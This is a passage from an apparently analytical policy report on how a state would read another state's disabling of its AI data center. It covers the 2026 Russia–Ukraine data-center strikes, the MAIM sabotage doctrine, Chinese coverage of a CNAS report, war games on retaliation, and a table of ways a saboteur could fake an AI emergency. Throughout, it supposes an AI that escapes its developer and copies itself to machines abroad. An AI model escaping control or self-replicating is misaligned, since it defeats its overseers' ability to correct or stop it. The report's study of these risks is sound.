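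Local officials were sometimes even vaguer. After the Sasovo strike, the region's governor said that a local company's roof had caught fire but did not name the company. Some Russian commentators criticized Yandex itself, comparing its outages with Sberbank's apparent resilience. A decree Putin had issued in August already allowed the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

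Putin first spoke of data centers on 15 October, at a business congress. "They started it. They shouldn't have started it," he said, as translated in Meduza's *'They started it. We're responding.' Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) took this as a warning that Russia was retaliating for the strikes on its data centers. Meduza found it unclear whether he meant Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers or the reverse. The Ukrainian agency УНН's *путин пригрозил Украине новыми ударами и заявил, что Россия лишь "отвечает"* (2026) read it as a threat of further attacks in response to strikes on Russian refineries. Reporters disagreed about what Putin was responding to, even though he was speaking in public, during an open war, about publicly known attacks.

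Neither government mentioned AI in its reported remarks on the strikes. Russia's leaders also claimed no military loss and said little about the inconvenience to civilians.

### Military workloads as a reason to attack

Russia's statements show how easily an attacker can describe a shared data center as military. The claim about intelligence data concerned particular workloads, but the one about fast internet would cover almost any provider in a country at war, since soldiers use the same networks as everyone else. Outsiders could not check either claim, and Ukraine could not reasonably publish a list of its army's suppliers to disprove them.

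Fedienko's denial does not rule out military use of the sites. A government has good reason to deny that an enemy has hit anything of military value, and military traffic may have passed through these sites before moving to other routes. ISW concluded that, whatever its stated reason, Russia was trying to damage Ukraine's economy and disrupt everyday digital life because its offensives that year had failed. Any military workloads may have given Russia a justification for strikes it wanted to carry out anyway. Ukraine attacked Yandex without such a justification.

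It is less clear that a host will assume its military workloads were the target. The Russian ministry announced its reason, so Ukraine did not have to guess, but Ukrainian officials still treated the strikes as attacks on infrastructure that everyone used. Russian leaders are not reported to have said that Ukraine was after military data at Yandex. Officials in state B, by contrast, would know that the defense ministry's payroll had run in the building and would have heard nothing from A. They might well suspect that the payroll, or some more secret workload, was the target, but the events of 2026 provide no evidence that they would.

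The case also suggests that A would do better to say afterward that it had no interest in B's military computing and regretted disrupting it. If A instead mentioned the payroll to show that the building was not purely civilian, this would sound to B like the justification Russia gave in September, and it would contradict A's account of an emergency.

### Retaliation in kind

Ukraine hit its first Russian data center 15 days after the 23 September attack on Kyiv and about three weeks after the Russian campaign began. There is a good case for calling this retaliation, because Zelensky gave the Russian strikes as the reason the same day, and Ukraine is not confirmed to have hit any Russian data center in the previous four and a half years of fighting.

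Ukraine had already been attacking Russia's economy, hitting refineries and then the warehouses of Wildberries and Ozon, the two biggest online retailers. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the data center strikes as a new phase of that campaign. Ukraine might eventually have struck Yandex without any provocation, in which case Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers affected the timing more than the decision.

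The retaliation did not immediately stop Russia's strikes. On 10 October, two days after Sasovo, Russia struck UkrSibbank's facility in Kyiv and a data center belonging to the provider Tenet in Odesa. Sputnik's October count of five data centers is lower than the count of eight companies whose sites Russia had damaged between late September and 8 October. This is weak evidence that Russia held back, because the figures come from different sources and one is a count of data centers while the other is a count of companies.

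Each side also dated the exchange from a different event. Zelensky started with the first Russian strikes on data centers. Putin insisted that Ukraine had acted first, which is hard to defend if he meant data centers alone, because Russia's defense ministry had been announcing strikes on them since September. His claim makes more sense if he was also counting refineries and warehouses. State A and state B would have a similar disagreement, with A dating the trouble from the AI system's escape and B from the overheating of its servers. If B then disabled a data center in A, B's officials would call it retaliation, while A's would see an unprovoked attack by a country they had just tried to protect.

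B might take longer than two weeks to retaliate, or never do so. Ukraine already had many long-range drones and crews who flew them every night. Russia claimed to have shot down 399 drones on the night of the Sasovo strike alone. A state at peace would have to assemble the means to retaliate and accept the risk of starting a war, whereas Ukraine was already fighting one. As in the Gulf, the outages were clearly deliberate and the attacker clearly hostile, so the strikes don't show how either government would have responded to an enemy that claimed to be helping.

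## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI program, and how China read one of them

Since at least 2025, American strategists have openly discussed attacking data centers to slow down a rival's AI, a goal that neither Iran nor Ukraine stated for its own attacks. One of these discussions made headlines in China in September 2026. If a cluster in state B shut down without explanation, officials there could already have read an argument for sabotaging their AI program.

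### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also expected the fear of sabotage to discourage states from racing to build it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would destroy both.

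A state with sole control of superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics. They also think sabotage is feasible, because most AI labs have lax security, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and the largest data centers give off too much heat to go underground easily. (The UAE may nevertheless bury some of its own.)

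*Superintelligence Strategy* gives loss of control as a reason for sabotage, alongside the fear of domination, because a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state. Both dangers arise from what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a large recursion in a rival state a clear case for sabotage, and add that even the state's allies would have reason to worry. MAIM therefore combines the emergency motive with the strategic one. A state that attacked a rival's recursion could truthfully say that it feared a loss of control, while also setting back a competitor.

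The possible attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished AI performs worse than its developers expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then physical strikes on data centers, which the authors thought would probably be unnecessary. In this report's example, state A attacked B's cooling controls, so an official in B who knew the paper could find A's method in it.

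To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on escalation ladders and to discuss their red lines, the developments that would provoke sabotage. They advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also propose verification, such as checks on where AI chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

They also see mild sabotage as a form of communication. When other communication has failed, a state can use an early attack to warn its rival that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow. In an emergency takedown, A might hope to reassure B by disabling only one cluster, but B's officials could read that as the first step of a longer campaign.

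### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this phrase and reject it. They argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, that other states could consider it an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments understand superintelligence better, until states can easily justify disrupting a rival's attempt to build it. The Chinese reaction in September 2026 suggests that norms have not yet changed to that extent.

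The RAND authors also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a state that stops its own program loses about as much as one that suffers sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined state toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection.

Poor intelligence may be a bigger problem for emergency takedowns. The RAND researchers warned that a state could attack too early because it had misjudged a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, noted that states struggle to observe each other's AI development and that sudden advances could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but argue that the race for superintelligence creates them with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defense of MAIM, but the danger to the host remains. If A knows too little about what B's labs are doing, it may disable a harmless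 system in good faith. B's engineers would then find no sign of an escape, and B's government would conclude that the emergency was a pretext.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM lacks some of what makes nuclear deterrence work, because retaliation would be less reliable and the victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither reliable retaliation nor a known attacker, because states would sabotage a threatening project in advance, and the risk of sabotage could deter a developer even if nobody ever identified the saboteur. If they are right, a saboteur has little need to claim its attack, so an acting state's silence after an emergency takedown would be much what B would expect from a saboteur.

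Critics also disputed how quickly a recursion would happen. David Abecassis argued that it might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. This affects how B should interpret a lack of warning. If Abecassis is right, A might have no time to consult B even if it meant well. If a recursion takes months, A would have had time to raise its concerns before any escape, and B would reasonably ask why it hadn't.

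*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions and describes the original argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. The original paper also recommends ways to make the threat of sabotage more orderly, so it is partly advice. A foreign official who has only heard of that paper may not know that it predicts sabotage as well as defending it.

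Mueller later helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This conflicts with MAIM if resilience means hardening data centers against attack. A host that could easily survive the loss of a cluster might react more calmly to a takedown, but data centers that are hard to sabotage would also be hard to shut down in a real emergency.

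### *Superpowers and AGI*

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on 27 August 2026 about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect competition between the United States and China. AGI generally means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program.

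The published summary of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is fairly cautious. It states that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, and that AGI is the guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not for China's AI community. It lists loss of control among five ways AGI could affect the balance of power. One of its nine recommendations is that the United States run a scenario exercise on how it could keep China from building AGI and when it might step in. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China on AI and to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The summary doesn't mention military strikes.

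The full report is more explicit. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins took the laggard to be the United States, but the quoted words would fit either country. Stokes thought such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Researchers have examined this assumption in war games and surveys. He also wrote that conventional munitions could destroy data centers, and that bombing them would "cross a major threshold" in relations with China.

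At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said he wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked backward from the science to the policy.

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the report and the event in one story on 4 September. The story opened with the idea that the United States should prepare for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers. Further down, it reported that Stokes wanted the government to consider strikes, possibly before China had AGI, and to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the newspaper that striking data centers over their possible future uses would be "the height of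 recklessness".

Other outlets' versions were less careful. Wilkins placed the event remark about nuclear weapons directly after the report's sentence on bombing, as though Stokes had been comparing the two. The OECD's machine-written entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) presented the option as a proposal and called it "widely criticized", although the *Post* had quoted only one critic. The German technology site WinFuture ran the headline *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) and told readers that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers.

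Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler had also urged Trump to discuss military AI with President Xi Jinping, according to CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Xi was due in Washington for the next round later in September, a few weeks after the story about strikes appeared.

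### The Chinese reaction

The Shanghai-based news site Guancha published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) on the morning of 4 September, citing the *Post*. The headline means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers", and the quoted words come from Hartung, an American critic. China.com's military channel ran the story the same day as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), changing "attacking" to "military strikes".

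Guancha left out Stokes's warning about a general war and his support for talks with China. The *Post* reported that he urged the government to consider preventive strikes, but Guancha used a verb closer to "threatened". It did acknowledge that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. It objected that merely discussing military strikes on Chinese data centers in public poisons the atmosphere. It described the data centers as civilian infrastructure and AGI as a technological hypothesis, and said technological competition is no reason for war.

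The next day, Kankan News's video report *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) went further. Stokes had spoken of the intelligence needed to justify a range of measures, but the report connected it specifically to military strikes. It also changed his "past era" to "the Cold War" when quoting him. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, told viewers that Americans were starting to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon, as something to contain and prevent. He compared AGI to the internet, a foundation for nearly all future technology, and asked whether anyone would call the internet a weapon.

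WinFuture reported that Chinese state media had likened such strikes to terrorism, but named no outlet. Neither Guancha nor Kankan News used the word.

Neither outlet quoted a Chinese official. Guancha included a paragraph on what "the Chinese side" has always advocated, including human control over military uses of AI and opposition to turning technology into a weapon. That language resembles official statements, but it doesn't show how the government reacted to Stokes. Government analysts could also read the report itself rather than a retelling of a newspaper story.

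The articles are better evidence of what the Chinese public would have heard before a takedown. Neither outlet discussed whether an AI could escape its developer's control and threaten China. Both presented foreign interest in disabling Chinese data centers as an attempt to hold China back. If Washington later disabled a Chinese cluster and said it was stopping an escaped AI, it would have to introduce an unfamiliar danger to people who already had another explanation.

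### How suspicion changes the odds

Suppose that B's officials have ruled out an accident and a crime, and know that A disabled the cluster. They still have to decide between sabotage and an emergency takedown. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how much A's behavior should influence them. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of sabotage afterward = odds beforehand × (chance that a saboteur would send the signal ÷ chance that a sincere actor would send it)

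The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose B starts with odds of 4 to 1 for sabotage, a probability of 80%. A then announces that it acted only to stop a dangerous AI and has no quarrel with B. Nearly every sincere actor would say this, but so would nearly every saboteur, because the claim is easy to make. If 90% of each would say it, the fraction is 1 and the odds remain 4 to 1, even if the announcement is true.

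Suppose A does something that 80% of sincere actors would do but only 10% of saboteurs would. The fraction is 10 ÷ 80, or one-eighth, so the odds of sabotage fall from 4:1 to 1:2, a probability of about 33%. B might still keep its forces on alert, but officials who wanted to wait before retaliating would have a much better argument.

If the same signal were absent, B's odds would rise to 18 to 1, because 90% of saboteurs but only 20% of sincere actors would fail to send it. A sincere government that failed to send it because it was disorganized could therefore look very guilty.

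Public talk of sabotage can hurt A by making B more suspicious from the start and by showing saboteurs which signals to imitate.

| Situation | Odds before | Saboteurs who send the signal | Sincere actors who send it | Odds after | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verbal reassurance | 4 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A signal that is hard to fake | 4 to 1 | 10% | 80% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
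| The same signal to a more suspicious host | 9 to 1 | 10% | 80% | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| The same signal after saboteurs learn to copy it | 4 to 1 | 40% | 80% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Both problems together | 9 to 1 | 40% | 80% | 9 to 2 | 82% |

In the last row, A's signal is still twice as common among sincere actors as among saboteurs, and B ends up slightly more suspicious than it was at the start of the first row.

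A single think tank report should probably shift B's starting odds only a little. American think tanks publish on almost every military option, whether or not their government is interested, and a careful analyst in B would take that into account. A series of such proposals, together with the strikes of 2026, would justify a larger change. B's politicians may react to the headlines more strongly than its analysts do. In a crisis, even weak evidence could influence them if everyone in the room remembered it.

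MAIM also weakens A's most natural explanation, that it feared an escaped AI, because a state following MAIM could honestly say the same. Commentators also mix fear of AI itself with rivalry between states. Wilkins mentioned Stokes's discussion of bombing alongside a 2023 proposal by the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky that countries be willing to destroy a "rogue" data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky feared that advanced AI would kill everyone, whichever country built it, whereas Stokes was writing about a race between two states. A reader in B could easily remember both as American plans to bomb data centers.

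### Observable differences, and how to fake them

The two motives can coexist. A's officials may be frightened by the AI and also pleased that B's program has lost a year. B would then want to know whether A would have disabled the same system on its own territory or an ally's. B can't observe that directly, but it can look at several kinds of indirect evidence.

| What B can look at | More likely after an emergency | More likely after sabotage | How a saboteur could fake an emergency |
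|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in the AI race | No connection to B's progress | Just before B finishes an important training run or overtakes A | Strike earlier than necessary, or wait for a minor incident to use as a pretext |
| What A spared | B's other AI clusters, saved models and chip factories | Less of the program survives | Destroy only the cluster that matters most |
| A's own AI work | A pauses similar systems at home | A continues, or speeds up | Announce a pause between training runs, or continue at a secret site |
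| Traces of the escape | Copies of the AI on machines in several countries | No copies anywhere else | Plant copies beforehand |
| What A took | Only what it needed to identify the system | B's model or research | Steal them months earlier, in a separate operation |

Timing may be the least useful of these. An AI system is more likely to be able to escape if it is near the frontier, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the risk to be especially high during a recursion. A rival would also most want to interfere under those conditions. A genuine emergency could therefore happen at a suspicious time, so B should not treat the timing as proof.

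B can learn more from what A spared. If A could have disabled B's other large clusters but left them running, it is less likely that A meant to sabotage the whole program. But B would need to know what A was able to reach, and A is unlikely to reveal that. An escaped AI might also have spread to other data centers, and a sincere actor would then have to disable more sites. In that case, counting the damaged sites would mislead B unless it could compare them with a list of the machines the AI had reached.

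A pause in A's own AI work would be stronger evidence, because a state that sabotaged B to get ahead would give up some of its gain by stopping similar work at home. This makes the pause a costly signal, meaning an act that would be damaging or self-defeating for someone with hostile intent to imitate. The signal's strength depends on how long the pause lasts and whether outsiders can check it. A would sacrifice very little in a three-day pause, and it may have more data centers than B knows about. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends inspections and chip-location checks to keep rivals in balance. These could also help outsiders verify a pause, if they existed before the crisis.

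A sincere government might still refuse to pause. Its officials could believe their own controls are better than B's, or fear that a third country would take the lead. Private companies run most of the advanced AI projects in the United States, and an American government might need time to find a legal way to stop them. If only 40% of sincere actors would pause, compared with 10% of saboteurs, a pause would still change B's odds a lot, from 4 to 1 in favor of sabotage to even.

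Copies of the AI in other countries could be the most persuasive evidence, especially if a government with no stake in the rivalry found them. Overheating may have damaged the servers, so B's own investigators might find little, and A could have planted traces when it was inside the building's systems. Independent investigators would have to establish when the copies arrived and whether they had spread by themselves. That could take weeks, but B would be deciding within hours whether to raise its military readiness.

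B also should not treat two signals as independent evidence, because a saboteur who fakes a pause has probably planted some copies of the AI as well. Two signals with a fraction of one-eighth each would move B's odds from 4:1 to 1:16 only if they were independent.

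## War games and surveys on retaliation for cyberattacks

Jacob Stokes, whose report alarmed Chinese commentators, thought cyberattacks on a rival's AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The evidence comes mainly from war games, in which people play leaders in an invented crisis, and from survey experiments, in which researchers show similar groups different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. Most of these studies found that participants hold back after a cyberattack, at least when few people die. But nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one state disables another's data center and says it did so to stop an AI.

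### A runaway AI, seen from Washington

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. In each session, 11 to 14 players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems, 26 people in Los Angeles were dead, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

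The players considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognized that they could hardly do both.

Officials in state B would begin in much the same position, with failing machines and several possible culprits. Once they knew that an AI was responsible, the American players in every session wanted international cooperation, including with China, which is encouraging for state A. But the players had learned about the AI from the game's organizers, whom they had no reason to doubt, while B would have to trust the state that broke into its cooling controls. The AI in the game had also killed people, and the only visible harm in B might come from the takedown.

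Players favored more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether further attacks were coming. A could try to reassure B by announcing that its operation was over, but it could not honestly do so if copies of the AI might still be running elsewhere in B.

In every session, players wanted to attack the runaway AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. Even before they knew the culprit, they considered isolating suspect data centers a sensible precaution. These Americans therefore accepted emergency takedowns in principle, at least when their own government carried them out. The game did not cover how they would feel if China disabled a data center in Virginia.

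Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. It published no vote counts, so the results show which arguments came up but not how many players agreed with them.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France worked through a different AI-enabled cyber crisis. In the exercises, their governments had to rely on whatever information the AI's developer chose to share, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. B could be worse off if the developer were foreign and did not want to admit that its system had escaped. The findings concern preparedness and do not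 show what the officials would have done to a state they held responsible.

### Three deadly attacks on the United States

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined retaliation more directly in three games. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes how senior experts from government, industry, academia and think tanks played the cabinet after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. At the end of each game, the organizers asked the players whether the country was at war.

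| Suspected attacker | What happened | Certainty about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Hoover Dam breached, thousands dead | High | 8 of 9 |
| China | Chicago's drinking water poisoned during a blockade of Taiwan | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Russia | Power grid down in winter, a few indirect deaths | Very low | 6 of 10 |

Most players in each game said yes, but they didn't all want to fight. Against Iran, they immediately called for military strikes. Against China and Russia, which have large nuclear arsenals, they looked for ways to respond without starting a world war, and some wanted to wait for proof of who was responsible. If B's leaders thought the same way, their response would depend partly on whether they could safely hit A back.

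Other events also affected the answers. Players in the China game concluded that the poisoned water meant war because China was also blockading Taiwan and had disrupted American military communications. They did not seem to think the poisoning was enough by itself. In all three scenarios, the attacker was trying to distract Washington from aggression elsewhere. In another CSIS game, *Red Kraken*, China also moved against Taiwan, and half of its ten targets for cyberattack involved the AI systems that increasingly run American transportation. People who have rehearsed such scenarios might easily take an unexplained AI outage for the start of a war, especially if a rival were holding a naval exercise at the time.

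The players' view of intent is more discouraging for A. They did not ask what the attacker had intended, and when the organizers raised the question, most players in all three games said it did not matter. One said the government had to deal with results. But these attackers were plainly hostile, and the players were discussing how much harm the attackers had wanted to cause. No scenario included an attacker who claimed to be protecting the United States. B might care more about intent if A had good evidence of an emergency.

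Deaths at B's hospital would make that evidence harder to accept. In the Russia game, the player acting as treasury secretary did not think indirect deaths made the blackout a real act of war, but others disagreed. In the China game, the chief of staff argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows people will die. A did not know that people at the hospital would die, but B could reply that many customers share data centers and that A should have expected a hospital to be among them.

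The players acting as heads of the cyber agencies also told their colleagues that they could do little right away to retaliate against Russian infrastructure by cyberattack, and that new options might take weeks. Some players considered sending an aircraft carrier or more troops to Poland, but one warned that such moves could lead to a miscalculation. Another thought that the American public would want to see a physical response. B's government might likewise move forces mainly to show its citizens that it was acting.

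A might not understand this. In a private US-China crisis simulation that Swaine helped organize (*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, 2026), the American team believed it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A government that has decided not to retaliate could therefore still frighten the other side.

Harding and colleagues do not generalize from their three games. The number of deaths, the certainty about the culprit and the strength of the adversary all varied between scenarios. The Iranian attack killed the most people and had the clearest culprit, and Iran was the weakest of the three adversaries. It is therefore unclear which of these factors made the players so willing to use force. The team proposes 30 to 40 more games to separate the factors' effects.

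### Evidence for restraint

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, found in an earlier study of American war games that players seldom escalated after cyberattacks. She told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that her own games usually have groups of four to six people playing roles such as head of state or finance minister. Discussion in a small group can reveal why people hold back, but a few such groups give only a rough idea of how often they would.

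A much larger study, *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), used 394 plays of a game called Tantalus by 1,090 people. Players chose an action, such as an attack, and then received threats from their opponents. They could change their minds before the action took effect, so the researchers could see which attacks the threats had prevented. Booth and Reddie report that threats were as likely to stop a cyber operation as a conventional attack. But players made such threats far less often when they expected a cyber operation, apparently because they considered it inevitable.

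Tantalus measured how threats affected attackers, not what victims did after an attack. But if B's government behaved like these players, it would probably not have warned A that it would punish an attack on a data center. A might take that silence to mean that B would tolerate a takedown, and learn only afterward that it would not. Real policymakers may also behave differently from players in an artificial setting, as the researchers acknowledge.

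Surveys also point toward restraint. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, asked Americans about retaliation for cyberattacks and for physical attacks with similar effects. Summarizing the result in an article for the Hoover Institution, Schneider wrote that the public thinks of cyberattacks as closer to economic sanctions than to bombs. She concluded that a Russian cyberattack was unlikely to provoke an emotional response that would pull the United States or its NATO allies into a war.

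This is encouraging for an acting state that uses remote methods, but the respondents were ordinary Americans, not ministers. The public in another country might be less forgiving, particularly if newspapers there had recently reported that foreigners were discussing attacks on the country's data centers. Public opinion can also change as the effects become clearer. People may see an overheated server hall as a technical problem at first, then as an attack on a hospital a day later, when they learn that the hospital relied on those servers.

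The surveys and the CSIS games do not necessarily conflict. People may see an attack as less serious because it was carried out by computer, but more serious if it kills thousands. CSIS did not run a version in which Iran bombed the dam, and its players might have responded even more aggressively to a bombing. In that case, the use of a cyberattack would still have restrained them somewhat.

### Nuclear and intelligence workloads

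Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a game with 580 players to test whether hacking threats to nuclear command systems would make leaders rush to use nuclear weapons for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Some teams knew that their own command system was vulnerable to hacking, and some had a way to hack the enemy's. Vulnerability alone did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged some to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch them, which would increase the risk of an accident. Teams that could hack the enemy's system were more inclined to attack its nuclear forces.

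This result suggests that if B's data center supported its nuclear forces, B would not necessarily launch anything after a takedown, but its officials might make an accidental launch more likely while trying to protect themselves. The players only knew about a weakness, however, and officials might react differently if they saw part of the system fail. The game also provides little evidence about attacks on a cloud data center that handles only logistics or maintenance records for the nuclear forces, although a shared building is more likely to house those records than the launch system itself.

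Losing intelligence workloads could leave B less able to check whether a larger attack was coming, just when it most needed to know. B would also be reluctant to say publicly what it had lost, so A's apology might mention the hospital and the bank but not the loss that worried B's leaders most. None of the games described here varied whether the target did intelligence work, so they don't measure how much losing it would raise the risk of retaliation.

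Physical damage to the machines is another gap. Most people would call A's method a cyberattack, but it could destroy as many AI chips as a fire. Kreps and Schneider's survey suggests that the public would react less strongly than if a missile had done the same damage. Officials running the AI program might care more about how long the chips would take to replace than about how they were destroyed. A takedown that switched the cluster off without damaging it would test the milder case, in which B loses time but can restart its work.

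### Fear of losing the race

RAND studied the AI race itself in another game, Two Moonshots. Players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. A second report titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six sessions.

Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Nobody attacked a data center in the game, so it cannot show how either group would have retaliated. But it suggests that two ministers in B could agree on who had disabled the cluster and still disagree about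 how much B had lost. A minister who expected AGI within months might see a three-month delay as a national defeat.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea of a decisive AI advantage as science fiction if they have no concrete evidence of one. That could make preventive war less likely, but it could also lead governments to underestimate the danger of a runaway AI. Leaders of a host state who think this way might not go to war over one lost cluster, but it would be hard to persuade them that the AI on it had been dangerous enough to justify breaking into their country's infrastructure.

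The same paper points out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which makes strikes on each other's data centers risky. This is consistent with the CSIS players' caution toward Russia and China. A host without nuclear weapons, or an acting state much weaker than the host, can take little reassurance from this.

### What players do not face

Volunteers in a two-hour game have no voters to answer to, no relatives in the hospital and no career to lose if they decide wrongly. This could make them reckless, because nobody will actually die, or unusually reasonable, because they are rested and colleagues are watching. Researchers could correct the results if they knew which effect was larger, but they can't learn that from the games themselves. Real leaders have sometimes taken part. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives considered responses to simulated Chinese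 cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but they also knew the attacks were invented.

A war game's organizers also influence its outcome. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because that increase came from the moderator, it isn't evidence of how China would behave. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) lists ten elements of a war game, including its scenario, rules and participants, and warns that weaknesses in any of them can make the game fail.

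Many games also give players information that a real cabinet would lack. *Navy – Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) describes a game about American infrastructure in which players were always told who was responsible for the attack. State B would spend its first hours trying to find out. Its cabinet might hold back because it suspected a broken chiller, and reconsider once it learned that A was responsible. A game that begins with a confirmed attack leaves out this period, when an innocent explanation could still calm everyone down.

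A more useful experiment would start with the outage in B and recruit officials from countries that might host such a data center. The organizers could give some groups an early explanation from A, others the same explanation two days later, and the rest none. They could also vary whether any of the hospital's patients died. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, so the method is familiar. It may be harder to persuade officials to tell foreign researchers openly when they would retaliate.

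## The cybersecurity dilemma: hidden access to power grids and to China's time service

To overheat B's servers at three in the morning, State A almost certainly had to break into the building's cooling controls some time before. Once B's investigators discover the break-in, they will want to know how long A had access and what else it was preparing to do.

### Buchanan's argument

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why such a discovery is hard to interpret. A state that wants to disrupt a particular foreign network usually has to get inside it first, study how it works and write code to suit it. That code can't easily be turned on a different target, whereas an army can build a missile at home and choose the target later. A state that wants to be able to disrupt a network in a crisis therefore has to break in long beforehand, even if it hopes never to do damage.

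States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using. It learned who their victims were, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they had.

Intruders can use the same access for spying, defense or attack. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at Sony and the Saudi oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intruder has. Intruders can also cause damage by accident. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), Buchanan mentioned Snowden's claim that a bungled spying operation had cut off Syria's internet in 2012, though Buchanan wasn't sure the claim was true.

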